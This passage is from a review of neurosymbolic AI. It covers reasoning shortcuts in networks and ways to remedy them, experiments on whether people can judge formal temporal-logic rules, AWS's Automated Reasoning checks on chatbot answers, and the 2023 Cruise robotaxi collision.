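Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check whether a set of rules fixes the meanings uniquely before anyone trains a network. They treat the meanings as unknowns in a puzzle. Suppose a network has four outputs, A, B, C and D, which should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. The method works as follows:

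1. A program confirms that the intended meanings obey the rules.
2. It excludes that solution and asks a logic solver for any other. Here the solver might return A = 0, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 3.
3. If the solver finds nothing, the rules fix the meanings. Otherwise the program picks an output whose meaning differs between the two solutions, fixes it to the intended one and searches again.

In this example, eight solutions use each number once. Fixing B as 1 forces C to be 2 and leaves two solutions, and fixing A as 0 leaves one. For a real network, fixing an output would mean getting people to label that concept.

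A quicker test would be to swap two meanings at a time and check that every swap breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that rules without shortcuts always pass this test, but that some rules with shortcuts pass it too. For example, suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the last, with 0 coming after 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but the outputs could also mean 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 without breaking any.

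The researchers tried their method on eight tasks from rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues' 2024 benchmark suite for studying shortcuts. The solver stopped counting at 10,000.

| Task | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that give every output a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of two digits (MNIST-XOR) | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of digits from 0 to 4 (MNIST-Half) | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 35 | 1 |
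| Equations with digits (MNIST-Math) | 4 | 0 |
| Patterns of shapes and colours (Kandinsky) | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| Rules about objects in a picture (CLE4EVR) | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| Driving scenes (SDD-OIA) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The last column excludes any reading that gives two digits the same meaning, so its zeros don't rule out every misreading. For example, MNIST-Half contains the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and a network can satisfy both by reading the 2 as 3, the 3 as 2 and the 4 as 3. A real network can merge digits in this way unless something prevents it.

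Each check took about half a second or less, although the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every set of rules. The tests on the last four tasks used only two to eight made-up examples, and a full training set might rule out some of the shortcuts. The driving results are still discouraging. In BDD-OIA, the shortcuts disappeared only after the method had fixed all 21 concepts, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels needed. In SDD-OIA, the method failed to remove the shortcuts within 100 rounds, which is puzzling because fixing all 21 outputs should leave only one solution.

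### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* measured how often networks actually take shortcuts under three methods: DeepProbLog, a probabilistic constraint layer; the semantic loss, the training penalty described earlier; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. For each method, the researchers trained networks until they had 30 that gave almost perfect answers, using training data that covered every combination of concepts. On the parity of three binary digits, all of them took a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% did, but none did when the networks read each digit separately.

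The researchers then made the tasks harder by leaving out most combinations of digits. In MNIST-EvenOdd, networks see only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can mistake even digits for odd ones, and vice versa, and still get the sum right, because 4 + 8, for example, equals 9 + 3. Another task uses only three pairs and requires the sum, the product or both. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a network finds most instances of a label and raises few false alarms. Each cell shows the score for answers, then the score for concepts.

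| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, even or odd pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Three pairs, sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Three pairs, product only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Three pairs, sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

These networks process each digit separately, so separate processing is not enough to ensure that they identify digits correctly when the data are narrow. A network trained with the semantic loss got almost every sum right while misidentifying almost every digit. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10 for concepts, so a score near 0 means that the networks' errors were systematic.

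The result is less extreme on BDD-OIA, a dataset of frames from real drives, each labelled with the possible actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and with 21 concepts. The researchers used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that actions obey the rules.

| Training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
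| Network trained on concept labels only, rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model without logical rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points. The network trained only on concept labels scored no higher than 60.3, so the rest of the shortfall probably has other causes, such as concepts that are hard to see. Some labels were also poor. In many scenes where a left turn was possible, annotators had marked as absent the concepts that would justify it.

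The model with the worst concepts beat the one with concept labels by three points on actions. A developer who compared them on actions alone would therefore choose the one more likely to fail under a new rule. The concept bottleneck model had the best concepts without logical rules, which suggests that the meanings came from the labels.

### Labels for concepts

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts. In the car example, labels for one of the three "stop" combinations reduce the 27 readings to 9, labels for two reduce them to 3, and labels for all three leave only the intended one. In the worst case, people have to label every combination, because a flexible network can fit the labelled ones and still get the others wrong. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. Many of these never occur on a road, and a network that processes each object separately can apply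 what it learns from one combination to another, but labelling still takes a lot of work.

Developers could have a large pretrained model do the labelling. Marconato and colleagues caution that such models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong, and those errors would end up in the training data.

### Extra tasks and extra rules

Training on several tasks that share concepts can work as well as labelling. In the experiment with three pairs of digits, networks that learned sums alone had concept scores of zero, while those that learned sums and products together scored 98 or more.

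The car could learn from emergency drives in the same way. If the training data also showed ambulance drivers crossing red lights and stopping for pedestrians, a red light on its own would lead to "stop" on ordinary drives and "go" in emergencies, while a pedestrian would always lead to "stop". This would reduce the 27 readings to four. Under those four, the car could still be wrong about whether a red light accompanies a pedestrian, but it would never mistake a pedestrian for a red light alone. This approach requires a second set of answers for training, and it isn't always obvious which second task would separate the concepts.

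Marconato and colleagues suggest that a developer can also add a rule that forbids "red light" and "green light" at the same time. Under this rule, a network that recognises a green light while a person is crossing must report a pedestrian to output "stop". The remedy requires training data that include such scenes, and they list no experiment that has tested it. It also can't be used for addition, because any added rule would change what addition means.

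Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tie each network output to one statement in a logic program. They report that this significantly reduces shortcuts on handwritten digits compared with earlier methods. In their main example, however, the rules state that a total of 5 means a 2 followed by a 3, which happens to be true in that training set. Reading the digits as 3 and 2 therefore breaks the rule even though they also add up to 5, so the rule gives the network much the same information as labels on the digits would.

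The paper also tests a different kind of shortcut, in which a network satisfies an "if" rule by never meeting its condition. The training data contain no labelled 6s, so the network has to learn them from the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, but then it learns nothing about 6s.

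### Remedies without labels

Two remedies need no extra labels. One is a reconstruction penalty, in which a second network tries to redraw the image from the reported concepts and the loss grows if the copy is poor. This discourages merging, because if the first network reads both 2 and 4 as 4, the second lacks the information to redraw them, but it doesn't prevent swaps. A perfect reconstruction penalty reduces the 27 readings for the car to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the 65,536 for the parity of three binary digits to 576. A developer can correct swapped digits by looking at a few images and renaming the digits, but renaming can't separate digits that the network has merged.

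An entropy penalty pushes the network to use all the concept values about equally often, although in real data some concepts are much rarer than others. The penalty is easy to add, but it does not guarantee that the values end up with the right meanings.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested both penalties on MNIST-EvenOdd, along with concept labels for two of the ten digits. The table shows the concept scores.

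| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for two digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy was enough by itself, and even with all three, the network trained with the semantic loss reached only 47.2. That network predicts the answers separately from the concepts, which gives it more freedom to get sums right with the wrong digits. On BDD-OIA, the entropy penalty raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1, less than half the gain from concept labels. Marconato and colleagues did not try reconstruction there, and they consider it impractical for street scenes because the second network would have to redraw a pedestrian against a busy background.

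### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get much more out of a few labels. Their network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The average position of a concept's labelled images is its prototype, and the network gives a new image a probability for each concept according to its distance from the prototypes:

p(c | x) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d²)

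Here d_c is the distance from image x to the prototype of concept c, and the sum runs over c and the concepts that compete with it. If the only candidates are 4 and 9, at squared distances of 1 and 3, the probability that the image is a 4 is about 0.88. The network could classify 4s as 3s only by placing most of them near the labelled 3 and far from the labelled 4, even though they look like the 4.

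The researchers compared this with ordinary DeepProbLog and with a version whose network was first trained on the same labelled images. For the first two tasks, that version also got more than 150 altered copies of the images. The scores are F1 scores for concepts.

| Task | Labelled images | DeepProbLog | Trained on the labels first | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 4% | 55% | 96% |
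| Shapes and colours (Kand-Logic) | 9 | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | 8% | 5% | 16% |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes clearly made the difference. The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks improved just as much, to 98% and 95%. On Kand-Logic, the labels did nearly all the work, since training on them first already gave 91%. On real driving scenes, the score doubled but stayed very low, and it varied between runs by about as much as the score itself. (DeepProbLog's 8% there is not comparable with the 39.4 in the earlier study, because the set-ups differ.)

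On BDD-OIA, adding more training images without concept labels made ordinary DeepProbLog's concepts worse, even though the labelled images stayed the same. The prototype version remained stable. This fits the theory, because when images are labelled only with answers, a network can do as well in training by using shortcuts as by learning the correct concepts.

Prototypes need a labelled example of every concept. DeepProbLog's score on Kand-Logic fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no label, and to 42% when two had none. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one label per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every image, but only if images of the same concept form a cluster separate from the others. Handwritten digits meet this condition fairly well, but a concept such as "the road is clear" covers scenes that look very different from one another.

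### Ensembles that expose the doubt

If labels are too expensive, a developer can at least try to find out which concepts are unreliable, though ordinary models give little sign of this. Suppose a network's data show that it must stop, but not whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light. A fair estimate would be 0.5 for each. Most models treat concepts as independent, so the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and "stop" gets only 0.75. Training penalizes this and pushes the network towards full confidence in one of the two, even if it is the wrong one.

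A 2024 method called bears avoids this by training several concept networks, usually 5 to 10, with a penalty that pushes them towards different readings. One might report a red light where another reports a pedestrian. Each network gives "stop" a probability of 1, so their average is also 1, but the average for each of the two concepts is 0.5. All the networks read green lights the same way, so the average for that concept stays high. A designer could program the ambulance to brake when the average for "pedestrian" is 0.5.

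Marconato and colleagues report that bears gives better warnings than other ways of estimating uncertainty, and that people need to label fewer concepts if they start with the ones it marks as doubtful. The shortcut remains until someone supplies those labels, and bears uses several networks, which take more computation to train and run than one. NeSyDM, a newer method, gets similar or better results from a single network that fills in the concepts step by step. Disagreement within an ensemble is a good sign of a shortcut, but agreement is only weak evidence against one because all the networks may have learned the same wrong meaning.

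## Tests of whether people understand the rules

Even when the symbol "pedestrian" in a network corresponds to actual pedestrians, a rule makes the system more interpretable only if people who read the rule can correctly predict what the system will do. Researchers often assert that people can do this but seldom test it, and the existing experiments give the claim little support.

### How often researchers test the claim

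Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret the formal rules. None of the 25 had tested this claim on anyone other than its own authors. Three cited social science in support, but none of the three used the cited findings in its method.

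In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) reviewed 59 studies that applied neurosymbolic models to language. Twenty met the goal of interpretability, but only according to their own authors.

In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) graded 191 studies themselves on whether a person can read what passes between the network and the logic and follow how the model reaches a decision. They rated 74 studies low, 110 medium-low, three medium, one medium-high and three high, so 96% got one of the bottom two grades. The standard is strict. One model with the lowest grade reasons with explicit rules, but a network computes the concepts in those rules, and nobody can inspect that step directly. The grades are for the models' designs, so they don't show how well anyone would predict what the models do.

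Researchers still make this claim. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026) survey the field task by task to explore how symbolic systems can make models more explainable.

The largest count covers explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers, of which only 128 (0.7%) had tested an explanation on people. This is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed tests that appear only in the main text. An earlier review that they cite read 300 papers from leading conferences and found tests with users in one out of five. By either count, most papers have no such test. In some of the papers that Suh and colleagues read, researchers argued that their method was explainable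 by design and so needed no test. Many of the tests were also weak, because they only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

### A faulty rule that looks right

Siu and colleagues ran their own experiment with signal temporal logic, a formal language that can state when something must happen. F[0,20] means "at some step from 0 to 20", and G[0,20] means "at every step from 0 to 20". In the experiment, a blue robot plays capture the flag on a grid. It has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, which never move.

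Suppose that the robot starts at home and has to follow this rule:

F[0,10](at flag) ∧ F[0,20](at home) ∧ G[0,20](away from red)

In English, the rule requires the robot to be at the flag at some step from 0 to 10, to be at home at some step from 0 to 20, and to stay away from red throughout. The robot starts at home, so it meets the second condition at step 0. It can then walk to the flag and stay there, obeying the whole rule without winning. The rule also allows the plan that comes easily to mind, in which the robot fetches the flag, returns home and wins.

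A correct version puts one condition inside the other:

F[0,10](at flag ∧ F[0,10](at home)) ∧ G[0,20](away from red)

Now the robot has to be at home within ten steps of being at the flag. The two rules differ by little more than the position of a bracket. Translating the faulty rule into English does not reveal the mistake, because "at the flag" followed by "at home" sounds like a sequence of events.

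### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

The 62 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public. Siu and colleagues also wrote to research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems, and 13 participants counted as familiar with it. After a tutorial and practice questions, each person judged 30 pairs of a starting position and a rule, and earned money for correct answers. There were three possible answers:

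- The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- The rule is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose.

The rules appeared as raw formulas, as decision trees, or as English text with each condition on its own line and indents to show which conditions belonged together.

On average, participants got 45% of their answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rules were valid.

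People tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In safety work, approving a faulty rule is the more dangerous mistake because it can cause an accident, whereas rejecting a good rule wastes time.

The format did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either, but all the rules were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

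Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, while the other participants were at least slightly less confident when they were wrong. Thirteen people is a small group, and experts in formal methods normally check rules with software instead of by hand. Still, a team may overestimate its safety if it relies on its most confident expert to approve a rule.

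### Does working through examples help?

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge rules better when they have to work through examples, a teaching method known as active learning. Siu was one of the researchers, and both teams worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In the new game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of opponents that stood still. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules under one of three conditions:

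| Condition | What participants did before answering | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing extra | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning | Drew example paths that were meant to obey the rule | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | Drew example paths, and a program rejected any that broke the rule | 67% | 40 minutes |

People in the active-learning groups had to draw three winning paths before calling a rule valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups and averaged 65% overall.

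The 65% score in the second experiment is not evidence that people had become better at the task since the first, in 2023, when participants scored 45%. The second experiment allowed only two answers, "valid" and "invalid", so random guessing would score 50%. Participants beat guessing by 15 points, compared with 12 points in 2023. The second game was also simpler, its rules were longer (43 to 97 symbols), and the researchers left out eight participants who appeared to have given up.

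The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from active learning. After the exclusions, each group had about 15 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 15 percentage points but not a difference of 5 points. Accuracy did not depend significantly on whether a rule was valid, so the bias towards approving faulty rules did not reappear.

The paths people drew help explain why the extra work achieved so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But when a rule was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who spotted the fault to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, found three ways to win, and concluded that it was safe. One participant described imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is a sounder approach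 because it means looking for a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to show that a rule is faulty.

### Judging a whole rule and understanding one decision

Defenders of symbolic rules can reply that these tasks are unusually hard. Participants had to consider every plan that a rule allowed, whereas a passenger who reads "stopped: pedestrian" only has to understand one event. Hurley and colleagues agree that judging a whole specification is demanding. They add that a single session may be too short for active learning to work, and that many participants were complete novices.

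Research on easier tasks gives this reply some support. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and others, who had asked students and researchers trained in temporal logic whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, though they had more training and only two answers to choose from. They still had more trouble when the sequence did not satisfy the formula. In one round, the numbers of right and wrong answers to such questions did not differ significantly.

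Students on a course in the specification language Z showed a similar pattern in a 2014 study. They correctly interpreted 89% of individual symbols and 79% of logical implications, but only 63% of operations that the specification left incomplete. People with training can read the parts of a formal rule fairly well, but they find it harder to notice what is missing.

The right test depends on how people will use the rule. If a dashboard explains each stop, the test should use single decisions. An engineer who approves a specification before anyone installs it has to consider everything it allows, which is much closer to what Siu and colleagues tested. Farchi noticed the missing ownership rule in the draft banking contract by reading it, but these experiments suggest that many other readers would have approved the draft.

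Familiar names may not make rules easier to understand. In the 1990s, Vinter and others tested computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. According to Siu and colleagues, formulas about real-world things led these experts to reason informally about the things instead of following the logic. A named concept such as "pedestrian" is supposed to help people read a rule, but it might also lead them to assume sensible conditions that the rule doesn't contain.

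### Showing people cases instead of formulas

If people find it hard to work out what a formula allows, software can work it out for them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called pick for people who ask a language model to write a formal rule. It works as follows:

1. The user describes the rule in plain English, and the language model writes several candidates, usually about four.
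2. A program searches for cases that some candidates allow and others forbid.
3. The user looks at two of these cases at a time and accepts or rejects each one.
4. The program drops any candidate that has disagreed with the user twice, and repeats the process until at most one is left.

In one of the tasks, a red light on a panel of coloured lights should be on at exactly one step. A tempting but wrong formula says that at some step the red light is on and then stays off for good. This formula also allows the light to come on at step 1 and again at step 3. Someone who sees that sequence can easily tell that it breaks the rule, and by rejecting it they vote against the formula without having to read the formula itself.

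Prasad and colleagues tested pick online with people who had programming experience. Some tasks used regular expressions, which are patterns that text has to match, such as the format of a valid time of day. Others used access-control policies, which state who may do what with which files or machines. A control group read the candidates and either chose one or said none was right. The other participants judged cases, with the candidates either visible or hidden. Each condition had 50 people.

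| Task | Right answer: reading the rules | Right answer: judging cases, rules visible | Right answer: judging cases, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: financial and legal documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
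| Policy: student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy: servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged cases did better on every task. For the words, dates and financial documents, the improvement was significant whether or not the rules were visible. For the times and grades, it was significant in only one of the two versions, and for the other two tasks it was significant in neither. Hiding the rules made no significant difference.

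In the task with words, 19 of the 50 people in the control group chose a pattern that matches only words with an even number of letters. The pattern is wrong because it doesn't match "aba", whose second letter is "b". In the task with dates, all four candidates were wrong, but most of the control group picked one instead of rejecting them all.

The policy results matter for guardrails on AI agents, because several of those systems rely on people to check rules that a language model drafted. Fewer than half of the control group picked the right policy by reading, even though these were short textbook examples. People who only read a guardrail's rules will probably miss some mistakes too.

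Judging cases also led to a safer kind of failure. Participants who used pick were two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with no policy. A user who gets no policy knows to revise the request, but users may not notice a slightly wrong policy until it has let in the wrong person. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so they report it only as an observation worth following up.

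The evidence is weaker for temporal logic, because this part of the study had no control group. Across three tasks about coloured lights, novices using pick reached the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people who knew temporal logic did so 43% and 44% of the time on the same tasks, but they had to write the formula themselves, whereas pick's candidates always included the correct one. Most of the advantage came from the task in which the red light had to be on exactly once, and the differences on the other two tasks were not significant.

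About a third of pick's users still failed to get the right access-control policy, which is too many if the policy protects medical records or bank accounts. The study also compared pick only with unaided reading, not with other tools that generate examples or tests. Still, it is the best evidence so far that people can check formal rules more reliably with the right help, and it comes from a different research group than the two robot experiments.

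Although pick helps people choose the rule they want, it doesn't make a rule easier to read or a neural network easier to predict. It describes every case in the rule's own terms. For the car with the dashboard camera, a case might be "pedestrian: yes, red light: no", and any sensible user would say the car should stop. If the network reported pedestrians as red lights, the user would not find out, because the case contains the word "pedestrian" and not the camera image.

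### Explanations of trained models

In all of these experiments, people judged standalone rules, but the claim about neurosymbolic models concerns rules attached to a trained network. Marra and colleagues argue that keeping the symbols explicit lets people trace a prediction back to the concepts behind it, correct a wrong concept, and perhaps retrain the model so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. They also say such explanations help people decide when they can justifiably rely on a system.

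In the Pong study by Delfosse and colleagues, researchers found the agent's shortcut by reading a decision tree. This is encouraging, but those researchers had built the agent. The result does not show how often an outsider would notice such a fault, or how often a reader would approve a faulty tree because it looked sensible.

Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Kandul and others, which found that people performed very poorly even when explanations increased their trust and sense of understanding. The review covered many kinds of explanation, so rules might do better. If they don't, a readable rule could make people rely on a system more without making them better at noticing its mistakes. Requiring people to engage more actively with an AI system's advice may reduce this problem. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people who had to do so relied on the advice more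 appropriately, though they disliked the effort.

A direct test would compare how well people predict a trained model's behavior when they see its concepts and rules with how well others predict it from its outputs alone. The test should include models that give false reasons, such as the network that reports pedestrians as red lights. The experimenters could count how many people in each group predict that this network would fail to stop for pedestrians when driving an ambulance.

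## Evidence from systems in use

Companies already sell and operate systems in which explicit rules check a neural network's output. Records from these systems cover use in real products and on roads, but they show how a rule works or fails more clearly than how much it helps.

### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

Automated Reasoning checks is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. It compares a language model's answers with a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

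1. A language model translates the policy document, passage by passage, into variables and logical rules.
2. The customer's own experts can review these rules, in logic or in structured English, and test them on examples.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in the main test) separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
4. A logic solver compares the translations. By default, the service reports the exchange as ambiguous unless all of them agree.
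5. The solver then checks the conclusion against the rules. An answer is "valid" if it must be true, "invalid" if it cannot be true, and "satisfiable" if it could be either.

In the paper's example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 fee for the discount, then 10% tax on the total. Their final price is (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. A 70-year-old with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no.

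The answer looks right, but the park sells credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents. Using them cuts the discount to 25%, which raises admission to $38.125 before tax. The visitor can cover $15 with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is (9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34, so the visitor can get in. The solver found both cases and reported the chatbot's answer as satisfiable. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly judged it valid.

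AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), when the service became generally available, and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest match in the technical paper by An and colleagues is a score of 99.4% for what they call soundness, which is 100% minus the share of all checked answers that the system wrongly approves. Rejecting a correct answer does not lower this score, so a program that approved nothing would get 100%.

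The paper's other figures give a different impression. The test used 1,689 answers, 1,131 of them valid, from the ConditionalQA-logic benchmark. The alternative was to have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge each answer.

| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
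| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Language model as judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 54.6% |
| Language model as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% |

When all three translations had to agree, Amazon's checks approved only 15% of the valid answers. They wrongly approved few answers largely because they approved so few overall. About one approval in 18 was wrong, compared with one in 14 for the judge with extended thinking. That improvement is much smaller than a customer might expect from the soundness scores.

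An and colleagues chose this trade-off for fields such as finance and health care, where a wrong approval can have serious consequences. When the service rejects an answer, it explains the problem, and the chatbot can use the explanation to revise its answer.

The solver is the most dependable part of the system. Three translations agreed on each of the ten wrong approvals, so the likely causes are a faulty rule, a mistake that all three models made, or an error in the benchmark's answer key. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges the risk of faulty rules, stating that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

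An answer can also depend on a fact that the policy has no variable for. AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. The service may approve the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to withhold a bad answer.

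Almost everyone who wrote the paper works at AWS, and they tested the service on a benchmark, not on customers' conversations. Their results show that the design is practical enough to sell, and they show roughly how it errs. They don't show how many wrong answers it has kept from reaching people.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

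Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical causes. Exponent's analysis is part of an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It gives this sequence of events, timed from the moment the taxi hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
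| −0.25 | The software detects something in the taxi's path and begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi pulled over because of a programmed response to collisions. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the response was meant to minimize safety risks and disruption after a crash. The software chose between pulling out of traffic and staying put, depending on what the taxi had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. If the software had recorded a frontal impact with the pedestrian, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

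Two of the inputs to this choice were wrong. The first was the location of the impact, which the software inferred from the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact. She was so close to the taxi that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the taxi's side. The second was the map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane and was allowed to stop there, but because of the map error the software kept looking for a place to pull over.

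The failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not affect this choice. After a collision, the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person. It therefore had enough information to apply a simpler rule that, after hitting a possible person, the taxi must not move until a human has checked. That rule would have kept the taxi still despite both errors.

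*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) makes a similar criticism. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that waiting briefly for them would have been justified, even if the taxi had blocked traffic. The paper also suggests that Cruise may have designed its taxis to clear the road because stranded ones had drawn heavy criticism.

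Exponent, by contrast, identified the false side impact as the root cause of the movement. Cruise updated its collision-detection software and stated that a taxi with the update would have stayed still. Both explanations are correct, since either a better position estimate or a more cautious rule would have prevented the dragging. But the more cautious rule would also protect people when the software misjudges a position in an unforeseen way.

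The rule made a stationary taxi move, which is worse than the earlier case of a perfect shield behind an imperfect detector, where the shield only failed to prevent some collisions. A different automatic check then limited the harm. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's motion, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds led to the final stop. Without that check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

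The crash also gives some support to those who want more rules. Koopman points out that the taxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing the taxi's lane, before she reached the Nissan's. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers who approach someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. If the taxi had slowed down, it might have hit her less hard or not at all, though Koopman doesn't estimate how much difference this would have made.

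It is less clear how much of her injury came from the dragging. When the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing, it wrote that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused" further injury. Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

Cruise paid for Exponent's technical analysis and supplied the data, and the public version is heavily redacted. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024), Exponent is known for working with defendants. But the main findings are unfavourable to Cruise, and Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Its account of the programmed response is therefore fairly strong evidence of how the rule contributed to the harm.

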